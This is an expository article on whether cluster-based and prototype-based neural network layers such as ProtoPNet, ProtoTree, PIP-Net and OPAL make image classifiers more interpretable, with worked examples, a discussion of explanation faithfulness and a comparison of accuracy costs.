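# Do cluster-based and prototype-based layers make neural networks more interpretable?

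## What a cluster centre is, and what it would take for one to be readable

Cluster-based and prototype-based layers compare what a neural network computes for an input with a stored set of learned vectors (lists of numbers). Researchers call these vectors cluster centres, prototypes or codes, depending on the design. Many argue that these layers make a network easier to interpret, because a person can read the stored vectors as a summary of what the network has learned. The main families are part-prototype classifiers such as ProtoPNet, which compare patches of an image with prototypes; clustering backbones, which group features as they process an image; and codebook layers, which replace a layer's output with entries from a fixed list. All of them use the idea, older than deep learning, that one vector can represent a whole group.

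### Representations and distance

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the new list to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The list that a layer computes for an input, or for part of one, is its representation at that layer. A photograph enters as pixel values and, some layers later, is represented by perhaps a few hundred numbers. Nobody decides beforehand what each of these numbers will measure, such as the length of a beak.

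If we treat these numbers as coordinates, each input becomes a point in a space called the latent space. Closeness there is usually measured by Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between coordinates. For example, the representations (1, 2) and (4, 6) differ by 3 and by 4, so the squared distance between them is 9 + 16 = 25 and the distance is 5. The calculation is the same with 500 coordinates.

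Training determines where the points lie. A network trained to name bird species tends to place photographs of the same species close together, even when their pixels are very different. Distance in latent space therefore depends on the task and the training data, and not directly on what looks alike to a person.

### How k-means finds a centre

The standard way to find cluster centres is k-means, an algorithm that Stuart Lloyd of Bell Labs devised in 1957 for coding signals. The user supplies the points and chooses k, the number of centres. The algorithm picks k starting positions, often k of the points themselves. It then alternates between assigning each point to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of the points assigned to it. It stops when the assignments no longer change.

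Take the points 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 and 11, ask for two centres, and start them badly, at 1 and 2.

| Round | Centres | Points nearest to each centre | New means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | {1} and {2, 3, 9, 10, 11} | 1 and 7 |
| 2 | 1 and 7 | {1, 2, 3} and {9, 10, 11} | 2 and 10 |
| 3 | 2 and 10 | {1, 2, 3} and {9, 10, 11} | 2 and 10 |

The centres are 2 and 10, which summarise the data well. K-means is designed to minimise the sum of squared distances from the points to their centres, which is 4 here. With a single centre, the algorithm returns 6, the sum rises to 100, and even the nearest points, 3 and 9, are 3 away from the centre. Anyone who saw only the 6 would get the wrong idea of the data.

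More centres always allow a lower sum (six centres bring it to zero), so we cannot choose the number of centres from the sum alone. The result can also depend on the starting positions. With three centres, starting at 1, 2 and 3 leads to 1, 2.5 and 10, while starting at 1, 10 and 11 leads to 2, 9.5 and 11. Both results have a sum of 2.5, but the first splits the low group and the second splits the high group. The three centres therefore partly reflect where they started, and a reader would be wrong to take them for three kinds of thing in the data.

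The procedure fits into a neural network with little change. Peng, Tsang and colleagues (2018), in *k-meansNet*, replaced hard assignment, in which a point belongs to one centre only, with soft assignment, in which every centre gets a share. For a point $x$, the share of centre $\Omega_j$ is

$$\frac{\exp(-\alpha\|x-\Omega_j\|^2)}{\sum_k \exp(-\alpha\|x-\Omega_k\|^2)},$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant that sets how sharply the shares fall with distance. With centres at 2 and 10 and $\alpha$ = 0.1, the point 5 belongs 83% to the centre at 2 and 17% to the centre at 10, and the point 6 belongs half to each. When one multiplies out the squared distance, the term in $\|x\|^2$ is the same for every centre and cancels. What remains is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, which is just what an ordinary layer computes. The weights are $2\alpha\Omega_j$ and the constant, or bias,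 is $-\alpha\|\Omega_j\|^2$.

Peng and colleagues call their network interpretable in its structure because one can state what each unit means. Training complicates this somewhat, because it updates weights and biases independently and recovers the final centres from the weights alone. Once a bias has drifted from the value given by the distance formula, the layer can assign a point to a centre with a high bias even when another recovered centre is nearer.

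Plain k-means leaves the points where they are, but many deep clustering methods move them too, as Aljalbout, Golkov and colleagues describe in *Clustering with Deep Learning* (2018). One common method adds the squared distance between each representation and its centre to the training loss, which pulls the representations towards their centres. With a centre at 2, the values 1, 2 and 3 might become 1.9, 2 and 2.1. Tight clusters in such a network are weak evidence that the inputs form natural groups, because training pulled the points together. A network could even bring the distance term to zero by mapping every input to a single point. Designers usually guard against this with another loss, such as one that requires a decoder to rebuild the input from its representation, though Aljalbout and colleagues note that such collapse is rare in practice.

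### Means, medoids, prototypes and exemplars

The mean of a cluster need not be one of its members. The medoid always is, because it is defined as the member with the smallest total distance to the others. If the six points above form a single cluster, 3 and 9 tie for medoid, each with a total distance of 24. Both are real points that a person could look at, but neither represents the half of the data around the other. Choosing a real member makes a centre easier to display but does not improve a bad cluster.

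The difference matters more with images, because the mean of many representations is a list of numbers that no photograph produced. To show it, a designer must either generate an image from it or find a real example with a similar representation. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), which introduced ProtoPNet, reports that an earlier network with a decoder failed to generate realistic prototype images when trained on natural photographs. ProtoPNet uses real examples instead. It replaces each learned prototype with the nearest representation of a training patch from the same class, a step called projection.

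A prototype in this technical sense is any learned vector that a network compares with its input to reach an output. It need not be a mean or a medoid. An exemplar is a single stored case.

The intuition behind these layers comes from rival prototype and exemplar theories of how people sort things into categories. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues argued that natural categories have no defining features and hold together by family resemblance. Psychologists then proposed prototype theories, in which people compare a new thing with the average member of each category, and exemplar theories, in which they compare it with all the members they remember. In *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) fitted both kinds of model to more than 500,000 human judgements of 10,000 small photographs. They measured similarity as distance between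 representations from machine-learning models, mostly deep networks. The two kinds of model did about equally well with the representations that best predicted people's judgements.

Exceptions are harder for prototype models to explain. *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory* (Hutchinson, Little and Osth, 2026) reanalysed an experiment with nonsense words in which an item such as "livazo" belonged to one category but differed by only one letter from "livamo", the prototype of the other. A prototype model predicts that people will keep putting such a word in the wrong category, but they get better at classifying it with practice. Hutchinson and colleagues favour exemplars plus forgetting, though they found that a mixture of prototypes and exemplars could also capture the data. Theorists on both sides agree that people classify by similarity, but they still dispute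 whether people compare items to an average. This weakens any argument for averages in particular that appeals to how people think.

### The claim and its premises

The strongest claim for these layers is that a person can inspect a modest number of centres one by one, which nobody can do with millions of weights, and that the network reaches its output by comparing the input with known cases, as people do. Chen and colleagues write that ProtoPNet's reasoning is "qualitatively similar" to the way ornithologists and physicians explain hard cases, and that its explanations are "actually used during classification". *Neural Clustering based Visual Representation Learning* (2024), which presents a clustering backbone, calls its forward process "fully transparent". The centres are few only compared with the weights, since ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species make 2,000. However, someone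 who wants to understand one prediction can start with the handful that score highest.

The claim needs five things to be true.

1. Each centre stands for one recognisable thing. The lone centre at 6 stood for two groups at once and resembled neither.
2. Closeness in latent space matches likeness to a person. If a network places two patches together for a reason that nobody can see, "this looks like that" is true of the vectors and false of the pictures.
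3. What a person is shown is what decided the output. The network works with a vector, and the person gets a picture that stands in for it.
4. People understand the model better, or make better decisions, when they have the centres in front of them.
5. All this holds outside photographs too. A patch of a bird is easy to look at, whereas a fragment of sound or the internal state of a language model has no obvious picture.

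A prototype can fail to pick out one consistent feature or fail to influence the output, and either failure can occur without the other. It might respond to a red throat in every photograph that has one but have almost no effect on the output. It might also affect the output strongly while responding to throats, twigs and patches of sky alike.

Even a centre that meets every criterion does not explain why a particular input was assigned to its cluster. *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (2019) points out that in a high-dimensional space, a clustering can offer only a few prototypical points for each cluster. Two sparrows in the same cluster may share a pose, a background and a wing pattern, and seeing them side by side does not reveal which of these put them there. The paper proposes explaining each assignment separately, by rewriting k-means as an equivalent neural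 network and tracing the assignment back to the input variables.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The premise about what decided the output concerns faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind a model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction.

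Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users come to trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. So a user study can be evidence that an explanation helps people decide better without being evidence that it is faithful.

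Researchers disagree about whether a built-in explanation, which comes from the network's own structure, is automatically faithful. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, holds that faithfulness is "given by construction" for inherently interpretable models, the only kind used by nine of the 43 people who answered its survey. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone has proven it. They point to attention weights, which set how much each word contributes inside a language network. Researchers had treated these weights as inherently interpretable until later experiments cast doubt on this.

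The disagreement about prototype layers concerns the pictures shown to people rather than the similarity scores. If the output is a weighted sum of those scores, then the scores did produce the output, and no experiment is needed to show it. But a person also looks at pictures of the prototypes. The backbone, the part of the network that turns raw input into representations, converts pixels into vectors, and a display method then converts a vector back into a picture. The layer's design does not guarantee that the picture shows what the vector responds to.

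There is no settled way to test for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this an open validation problem, since every test is a proxy for a process that nobody observes directly. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that accepted tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. One test keeps only the parts of the input that the explanation names and checks whether the prediction survives. Another deletes those parts and checks whether the prediction falls. Suppose that either the beak or the wing is enough to identify a bird. An explanation that names the beak does well on the keeping test and badly on the deleting test, because the wing is still there. Both tests work as intended but measure different things, so a report that an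 explanation "is faithful" is incomplete unless it names the test. Because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, Jacovi and Goldberg would replace the yes-or-no verdict with an assessment of how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and range of inputs.

### More interpretable than what?

Designers who call their networks "more interpretable" do not all compare them with the same thing. Peng and colleagues contrast their network with ordinary ones that researchers explain afterwards through visualisation. Chen and colleagues contrast ProtoPNet with heat maps, which mark the regions of an image that mattered but do not point to similar cases. The single neurons of an ordinary network are easier to improve on, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

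Two other comparisons are more demanding. An ordinary network can provide a kind of "this looks like that" explanation without a special layer if we retrieve the training images whose representations lie closest to that of a new image. A researcher can also run k-means on the representations of a finished network, which leaves the network unchanged. If these post-hoc clusters are as readable as built-in ones, the built-in layer needs another justification, such as its exact role in computing the output. Aljalbout and colleagues say that a clustering loss during training usually gives better results than clustering afterwards. But they measure results by agreement with known labels, such as which digit a handwritten image shows, and a cluster can match a label well without its centre being any easier to read.

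*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) calls intrinsic interpretability a key advantage of part-prototype models and assesses three of them on 22 metrics, 13 of them new. Because it compares these models only with each other, it can show which does better on each metric but not whether any of them does better than a plain search for the nearest training image.

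Results for a related method, the sparse autoencoder, show that a score can be misleading without a baseline. Researchers train these networks on the activations of a finished model (the numbers its layers output) to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on language models with constrained versions, in which one component was fixed at random values or held close to them. The ordinary versions scored 0.90 on an automated measure of interpretability, and the constrained ones scored 0.87. On a test of targeted edits to the model, the ordinary versions scored 0.72 and the constrained ones 0.73. In a separate experiment on artificial data with 3,200 known directions, one popular design accounted for about two thirds of the variance but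 recovered only 3 of the directions, though another design recovered nearly all of them.

One handicapped version could still do some learning, because its directions could move as long as their cosine similarity to the random starting values stayed at 0.8 or above. Even so, a score of 0.90 looks much less impressive next to 0.87. A researcher could easily build the same control for a prototype layer by fixing the prototypes to randomly chosen training patches, training the rest of the network as usual, and scoring the fixed and learned versions in the same way.

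## Classifiers that compare image patches with learned prototypes

ProtoPNet's direct predecessor compared whole images. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) attached a prototype layer to an autoencoder, in which one network (the encoder) compresses the input and another (the decoder) rebuilds it. They trained the model on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The encoder reduces an image's 784 pixels to 40 numbers, and the prototype layer computes the squared distance from these numbers to each of 15 prototypes. The next layer uses learned weights to compute a weighted sum of the 15 distances for each digit from 0 to 9. A softmax then turns the ten sums into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total of the results.

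In the simplest version of the design, each digit has one prototype, and the distance to that prototype has a weight of -1 for that digit and 0 for the others. The network therefore always picks the digit with the nearest prototype. If the network learns the weights instead, the distances to all 15 prototypes can affect every digit's probability.

A prototype has the same form as an encoded image, so the decoder can turn it into a picture. To make that picture look like a digit, Li and colleagues added two terms to the loss, besides the usual penalties for wrong labels and poor reconstruction. One term pulls each prototype towards its nearest training example, since vectors close together should decode to similar pictures. The other pulls each training example towards its nearest prototype, so that the examples gather around the prototypes. The network labelled 99.22% of the test digits correctly,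 against 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network, so the prototypes barely reduced accuracy on this easy task.

The decoder failed on natural photographs, so several of the same researchers designed ProtoPNet, which has no decoder and compares patches instead of whole images.

### How ProtoPNet scores a photograph

ProtoPNet starts with a convolutional backbone, a network that applies the same small filters at every position, so its output keeps the layout of the image. Chen and colleagues used backbones pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For a bird photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the output is a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that represents one patch of the photograph. A prototype is a vector of the same length, and each of the 200 bird species in the CUB dataset has ten of its own.

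For each prototype, the network computes the squared distance $d^2$ to all 49 patch vectors and converts each distance into a similarity:

$$\text{similarity} = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If it is 0.0001, a perfect match scores about 9.2, a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69, and the score approaches zero as the distance grows. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities, so a prototype of a head scores the same wherever the head is in the photograph. For each species, the last layer multiplies each prototype's score by a weight for that species and adds up the results.

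Suppose there are only two species, A and B, with two prototypes each. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and -0.5 for the other, the values Chen and colleagues used at the start of training.

| Prototype | Squared distance to the nearest patch | Similarity | Weight for A | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.1 | 2.40 | 1 | -0.5 |
| A2 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 | -0.5 |
| B1 | 0.5 | 1.10 | -0.5 | 1 |
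| B2 | 4 | 0.22 | -0.5 | 1 |

Species A scores 2.40 + 0.69 - 0.5 × (1.10 + 0.22), or about 2.43. Species B scores 1.10 + 0.22 - 0.5 × (2.40 + 0.69), or about -0.22. A softmax turns these scores into a probability of 93% for A. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 on a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 on a prototype of its wing.

### Training, projection and the last layer

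Training has three stages. In the first, the network learns the backbone and the prototypes together while the last layer stays at 1 and -0.5. The loss is a weighted sum of three terms. The classification term is the usual cross-entropy, which is high when the network gives the right species a low probability. The other two are

$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{j:\,p_j\in P_{y_i}}\;\min_{z}\|z-p_j\|^2, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{j:\,p_j\notin P_{y_i}}\;\min_{z}\|z-p_j\|^2,$$

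where $n$ is the number of training photographs, $z$ runs over the patch vectors of photograph $i$, and $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes of its species. The clustering term falls when each photograph has at least one patch close to a prototype of its own species. The separation term falls when all its patches lie far from the prototypes of other species. If the photograph in the example does show species A, it adds 0.1 to the first sum and -0.5 to the second.

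The separation term also makes training favour prototypes of features that only one species has. If two species both have yellow feathers, a "yellow feathers" prototype for one will match photographs of the other, and the loss penalises that.

The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the representation of one training patch. To display a prototype, Chen and colleagues enlarge the grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draw the smallest rectangle that contains the 5% of pixels with the highest similarity.

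Projection changes the prototypes' values, so it could change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that it will not if the prototypes move only a little and the top two scores are far enough apart. Their bound on how much one score can change is $m'\log((1+\delta)(2-\delta))$, where $m'$ is the number of prototypes per class and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, limits how far the prototypes may move. With ten prototypes per class, the bound is at least 6.9 for any $\delta$, so the proof covers only photographs whose top two scores differ by about 14 or more. For closer decisions, a designer has to measure accuracy before and after projection.

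The third stage changes only the last layer. An extra penalty pushes the weights between each species and the other species' prototypes from -0.5 towards zero, to avoid explanations of the form "this is species A because it does not look like species B". If those weights were exactly zero, the scores in the example would be 3.09 and 1.32. Species A would still win, with a probability of 85%, and each score would consist only of evidence in favour of that species.

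### Sharing prototypes: ProtoTree and ProtoPool

The number of prototypes in ProtoPNet grows with every new species. Two later designs cut it from 2,000 to about 200 by letting species share prototypes.

In *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) replaced the weighted sum with a binary decision tree. Each branching point of their network, ProtoTree, has one prototype. If the distance from that prototype to the nearest image patch is $d$, the network sends the photograph to the right with weight $\exp(-d)$ and to the left with the remaining weight. A distance of 0.1 gives the right branch a weight of 0.905, and a distance of 2 gives it 0.135. A path's weight is the product of the weights along it, so a path that turns right at a prototype with distance 0.1 and left at one with distance 2 has a weight of 0.905 × 0.865, or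 about 0.78. Each path ends in a probability for each species, and the prediction is the weighted average of these probabilities over all paths.

These soft branches make training possible but are hard to read, because every path contributes to every prediction. Nauta and colleagues therefore tested a hard version that follows only the more likely branch at each point. Accuracy on CUB fell from 82.20% to 82.07%, and the two versions gave the same prediction for 98.7% of the test photographs. A tree of height 9 starts with 511 prototypes. Removing branches that ended in nearly uniform probabilities left about 202. Each prediction then used 8.3 prototypes on average and at most 9. Projection made almost no difference to accuracy, because the learned prototypes were already very close to real patches.

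A tree can also use the absence of a feature as evidence. This reduces the number of prototypes needed, but Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) objected in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* that it can produce weak explanations. A tree might call a bird a sparrow because the photograph shows no red feathers, long beak or wide wings, but many other species also lack these features.

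Their alternative, ProtoPool, keeps ProtoPNet's weighted sum but draws all prototypes from a common pool, with 202 prototypes for CUB. Each species has up to ten slots, and each slot starts with equal weights of about 0.005 on every prototype in the pool. During training, the Gumbel-Softmax function adds random noise to these weights and sharpens them until nearly all the weight in a slot is on one prototype. Another loss term discourages slots of the same species from converging on the same prototype. Two species of yellow warbler can then share a prototype for yellow feathers and have different prototypes for heads and wings.

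ProtoPool also computes a prototype's score differently. ProtoPNet takes the highest similarity in the grid, so a prototype that matches plain sky scores highly on any photograph full of sky. ProtoPool subtracts the average similarity over the grid from the highest one, which favours prototypes that match a small part of the image. If every patch has a similarity of 6, the score is zero. In an example from the paper, a prototype of striped wings had a maximum similarity of 6.10 and an average of 0.52, giving a score of 5.58.

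### PIP-Net's scoring sheet

Both of these designs still learn prototypes mainly from class labels. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, in *PIP-Net* (2023), argued that, as a result, similarity in latent space may not match what looks similar to a person. If a class contains every picture with a sun or a dog, a network can do well with one prototype that responds to both. PIP-Net therefore learns its prototypes in two steps, the first without class labels.

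PIP-Net uses each channel of the backbone's output (each position in the patch vectors) as a prototype, instead of storing separate prototype vectors. At every cell of the grid, a softmax over the channels makes the values sum to 1, which pushes each patch towards a single prototype. The network then takes each channel's highest value over the grid as that prototype's presence score, which lies between 0 and 1.

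In the first training step, the network receives two altered versions of the same photograph, for example with different colours, and is trained to give matching patches the same prototype. The loss for a pair of patches is the negative logarithm of the dot product of their two vectors. In an example with two channels, if both vectors are (0.9, 0.1), the dot product is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If one vector is (0.9, 0.1) and the other is (0.1, 0.9), the dot product is 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.71. The network could bring this loss to zero by giving every patch the same prototype, so a second term requires each prototype to appear at least once in every batch of training images.

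In the second step, the network also learns to classify, using a last layer that connects the prototypes to the classes through weights that cannot be negative and are mostly zero. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues compare this layer to a scoring sheet on which each part found in the image adds points to a class. If the network finds no relevant part, all classes score close to zero and it can return no prediction, whereas ProtoPNet's softmax always assigns the species probabilities that add up to 100%, even for a photograph of a car. The designer does not need to fix the number of prototypes in advance, because the number of channels is only an upper limit and training leaves many of them unused.

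### Prototypes on frozen and finished networks

All the networks so far adjust the backbone while they learn the prototypes. In 2025 and 2026, several groups kept the backbone frozen. *Tell me why* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2025) presents ProtoFM, which is built on vision foundation models, large networks trained on vast image collections for reuse in many tasks. Only a small added module of about a million parameters is trained. It compares each patch with the prototypes by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and averages the highest values for each prototype. A last layer with positive weights then adds up these averages for each class. Turbé and colleagues chose foundation models trained partly on objectives for individual patches, because such models are good at marking out objects and so should represent local detail well.

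*Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) applies a frozen backbone to a much narrower task, telling male from female mountain gazelles. The classifier's last layer has no negative weights and no constant term, so each score is exactly the sum of its prototypes' contributions. Training changes only the prototypes, their thresholds and the last layer's weights.

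*Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) takes its prototypes from an already trained classifier. The method first uses non-negative matrix factorisation to break the network's outputs for images down into a few components that add together without cancelling. These components serve as candidate prototypes. The method then scales them so that their sum comes as close as possible to the weight vector that the network uses to recognise a class, which has 512 entries in a ResNet-34. A few components usually cannot reproduce 512 numbers exactly, so the method spreads the remainder over all of them. The prototypes then add up to the original weights, but each differs slightly from the component that the factorisation found.

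*EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original predictions in another way. It multiplies every patch vector by an invertible matrix $U$ and the weights of the last layer by the inverse of $U$, so the two changes cancel. Suppose that a patch vector is (3, 4) and a class has weights (1, 2), which gives a score of 3 + 8 = 11. A suitable rotation turns the vector into (0, 5) and the weights into (-0.4, 2.2). The score is still 11, but only the second channel of the patch vector is now nonzero. *EPIC* defines a channel's purity as its value divided by the length of the patch vector, so the second channel's purity rises from 0.8 to 1 in this example. Training adjusts only $U$, to raise purity on the images that activate each channel most. Five of those images then illustrate the channel.

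Neither method reduces accuracy, since the classifier gives the same answers as before. In *OPAL*, Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) object that a frozen backbone limits how good the prototypes can be. If the network never learned to separate beaks from branches, rearranging its output may not separate them either.

### Fixed prototypes in OPAL

OPAL trains the backbone but fixes the prototypes before training begins. Earlier designs have to find prototypes in a latent space that keeps changing as the backbone learns, which is one reason they need several training stages and extra loss terms. Carretero and colleagues avoid this by giving each class five channels of its own. The prototypes are the axes of those channels, so there are 1,000 for CUB, at right angles to each other. The backbone must learn to map useful bird parts onto these axes.

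As in PIP-Net, OPAL applies a softmax across the channels at each cell and keeps the highest value of each channel. It then rescales the resulting list to length 1 and measures its distance to an anchor for each class, a vector with equal entries in that class's five channels and zeros elsewhere. The rescaling affects all classes equally, so the nearest anchor always belongs to the class whose five channels have the highest sum, with every channel counting equally. Training uses only the classification loss, and there is no projection.

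The anchor also favors spreading the evidence across a class's channels. If all five channels of a class respond equally and no others respond, the distance to its anchor is zero. If only one of the five responds, the distance is 1.05, not far below the 1.41 for a class with no response. Classes don't share prototypes, however, so a yellow feather that occurs in ten species needs a separate channel for each.

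### What prototypes cost in accuracy

A fair estimate of the accuracy lost by using prototypes requires an ordinary classifier with the same backbone and training images. The table gives results on CUB from the two papers that make this comparison for several backbones. Chen and colleagues cropped the photographs to the bird, and the training methods differ, so results can be compared within each row but not between the two designs.

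| Design | Backbone | With prototypes | Ordinary classifier | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (2018) | VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 |
| ProtoPNet (2018) | VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
| ProtoPNet (2018) | ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | -3.1 |
| ProtoPNet (2018) | ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | -3.5 |
| ProtoPNet (2018) | DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | -0.3 |
| ProtoPNet (2018) | DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | -2.1 |
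| OPAL (2026) | ResNet-50 | 80.8% | 72.6% | +8.2 |
| OPAL (2026) | EfficientNet-V2 L | 86.9% | 84.1% | +2.8 |
| OPAL (2026) | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 85.6% | 84.2% | +1.4 |
| OPAL (2026) | ConvNeXt-Base | 86.3% | 82.1% | +4.2 |

In 2018, prototypes lowered accuracy by up to 3.5 points on four backbones and raised it on the two oldest. ProtoPNet also depended on cropping, since single networks reached only 72.7% to 75.7% on full photographs, 4 to 6 points less than the same designs on cropped ones. Adding up the scores of three networks raised accuracy on cropped photographs to 84.8% but tripled the number of prototypes.

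The results for the designs with shared prototypes are harder to interpret. Nauta and colleagues report 82.2% accuracy for ProtoTree against 79.2% for ProtoPNet. But ProtoTree had a larger backbone pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, whereas ProtoPNet's was pretrained on ImageNet. The tree itself may have contributed little to the difference. When Rymarczyk and colleagues used a backbone of the same size as ProtoTree's, also pretrained on iNaturalist, ProtoPool reached 85.5%. With a ResNet-34 it reached 80.3%, slightly above ProtoPNet, which used about eight times as many prototypes, and 2 points below the ordinary ResNet-34 that Chen and colleagues had trained.

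Carretero and colleagues found that OPAL matched or beat the ordinary classifier in 39 of 45 comparisons across nine backbones and five datasets, with an average gain of 2.9 points and a worst loss of 1 point. This result should be treated with caution because the shared training recipe may have suited the ordinary classifiers badly. Their ordinary ConvNeXt-Base did worse than the much smaller ConvNeXt-Tiny on CUB, and nearly 6 points worse on a dataset of car models, although a larger network of the same family should not normally do worse.

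The other reason comes from the paper's tests of OPAL's components. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, the full design gained 1.56 points on average over the five datasets. A version with the fixed anchors but without the competition between channels or the maximum over the grid gained 1.28. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the anchors, which a classifier could use without explaining anything in terms of parts. OPAL does show that localised parts need not lower accuracy once the anchors are in place. Without the anchors, the competition and the maximum together cut accuracy on CUB from 84.2% to 54.6%.

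Carretero and colleagues also compare eight rival designs with the ConvNeXt-Tiny baseline and report that ProtoPNet scores 5 points lower. Its score of 79.2% is the one Chen and colleagues obtained with a ResNet-34, so the deficit combines the effects of the prototypes and an older backbone. Even the choice of similarity measure can matter more than the prototypes. In *Beyond L2*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) credit earlier work on ProtoPNeXt with showing that using cosine similarity instead of Euclidean distance is the main reason recent prototype networks reach state-of-the-art accuracy.

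### How many prototypes a person has to inspect

The number of prototypes a person has to look at depends on whether they want to understand the whole model or a single prediction. Understanding a whole model trained on CUB means looking at 2,000 prototypes for ProtoPNet, 1,000 for OPAL, and about 202 each for ProtoTree and ProtoPool. EPIC has one prototype per backbone channel, or 512 for a ResNet-34, and shows five images for each prototype.

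OPAL uses five prototypes to explain a single prediction, ProtoPool at most ten, and the hard version of ProtoTree at most nine. Averaging five trees raised ProtoTree's accuracy to 87.2% and its limit to 45 prototypes. For ProtoPNet, Chen and colleagues explain a prediction mainly through the ten prototypes of the predicted species, while Nauta and colleagues count all 2,000 because the calculation uses all of them.

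Both counts are defensible. The ten prototypes show why a species scored highly, but they cannot show whether another species scored higher. Soria and colleagues propose a way to find how many prototypes are enough. Their simplest method lists prototypes from the highest similarity down and stops as soon as the listed similarities guarantee the prediction, whatever the remaining ones are. This is possible because the remaining similarities cannot exceed the last one listed and, in ProtoPNet, cannot fall below zero.

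In the example with two species, the list starts with A1 at 2.40. A1 alone doesn't prove that A wins, because B's two prototypes could each score almost as much and together outweigh it. The next on the list is B1 at 1.10. B2 can then add at most another 1.10, so B's total is at most 2.20, while A's is at least 2.40. Two of the four prototypes are therefore enough to prove that A must win. An explanation that showed only A's prototypes would have left out one of these two, B1. The number of prototypes the list needs varies from one photograph to the next, and nobody can know it before the network has processed the image.

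## Networks that group features as they compute

The prototypes of ProtoPNet and its successors sit near the end of the network, after an ordinary backbone has done most of the computation. Other designers make clustering part of the computation, either in the output layer or throughout the backbone. They call these networks transparent or interpretable, but the networks use two very different kinds of cluster centre.

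Persistent centres stay the same once training ends. The network compares every new image with these centres, so a person who examines them may learn something about the training set. The network computes per-image centres from the features of the image it is processing, then discards them. They are like the colours a photo editor picks when it reduces a picture to its four main colours, which summarise only that picture. A beach might give two blues and two yellows, and a forest four greens.

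Per-image centres alone therefore cannot show what a network has learned from its training data. That knowledge is in the weights that turn pixels into features and determine which features count as similar. A researcher could run k-means on the centres from thousands of images, but that would be a post-hoc explanation, and the same procedure works on the features of an ordinary network.

### Persistent centres: TELL and Deep Nearest Centroids

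*XAI Beyond Classification* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents TELL, a clustering network, as inherently interpretable. TELL develops k-meansNet (2018), in which a layer's weights and biases start out as functions of the k-means centres. For example, with centres at 2 and 10 and $\alpha$ = 0.1, the weights are 0.4 and 2, and the biases are -0.4 and -10. A point at 5.5 scores 0.4 × 5.5 - 0.4 = 1.8 for the first centre and 2 × 5.5 - 10 = 1 for the second, so the network assigns it to the first centre, which is nearer.

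Peng and colleagues untied k-meansNet's biases from its weights to avoid a trivial solution, so the biases can drift from these values during training. If the second bias rises to -9, the second score becomes 2, and the point at 5.5 now goes to the centre at 10. Anyone can check for this by computing the bias each recovered centre should have and comparing it with the learned bias.

Even without drift, knowing what each weight represents does not make the clusters meaningful. In the 2018 experiments, an autoencoder reduced each image to ten numbers before the clustering layer. The clusters matched the labels of 87.8% of the MNIST digits, compared with 78.3% for ordinary k-means on the same kind of features. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, they matched only 20.2%, compared with about 10% for guessing. The weights were equally well defined in both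 cases, but the cluster centres for the photographs did not represent the ten kinds of object.

Deep Nearest Centroids has persistent centres too, but it learns them using class labels. Wang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids*, removed the last layer of an ordinary classifier and gave each class several centres, called sub-centroids. The network assigns an image to the class of the nearest sub-centroid. Having several helps when a class contains things that look different. Suppose the members of class A lie near 0 and 10 on a line, and those of class B near 6. A new point at 9 is closer to B's mean than to A's mean of 5, but if A has sub-centroids at 0 and 10, the network correctly assigns the point to A.

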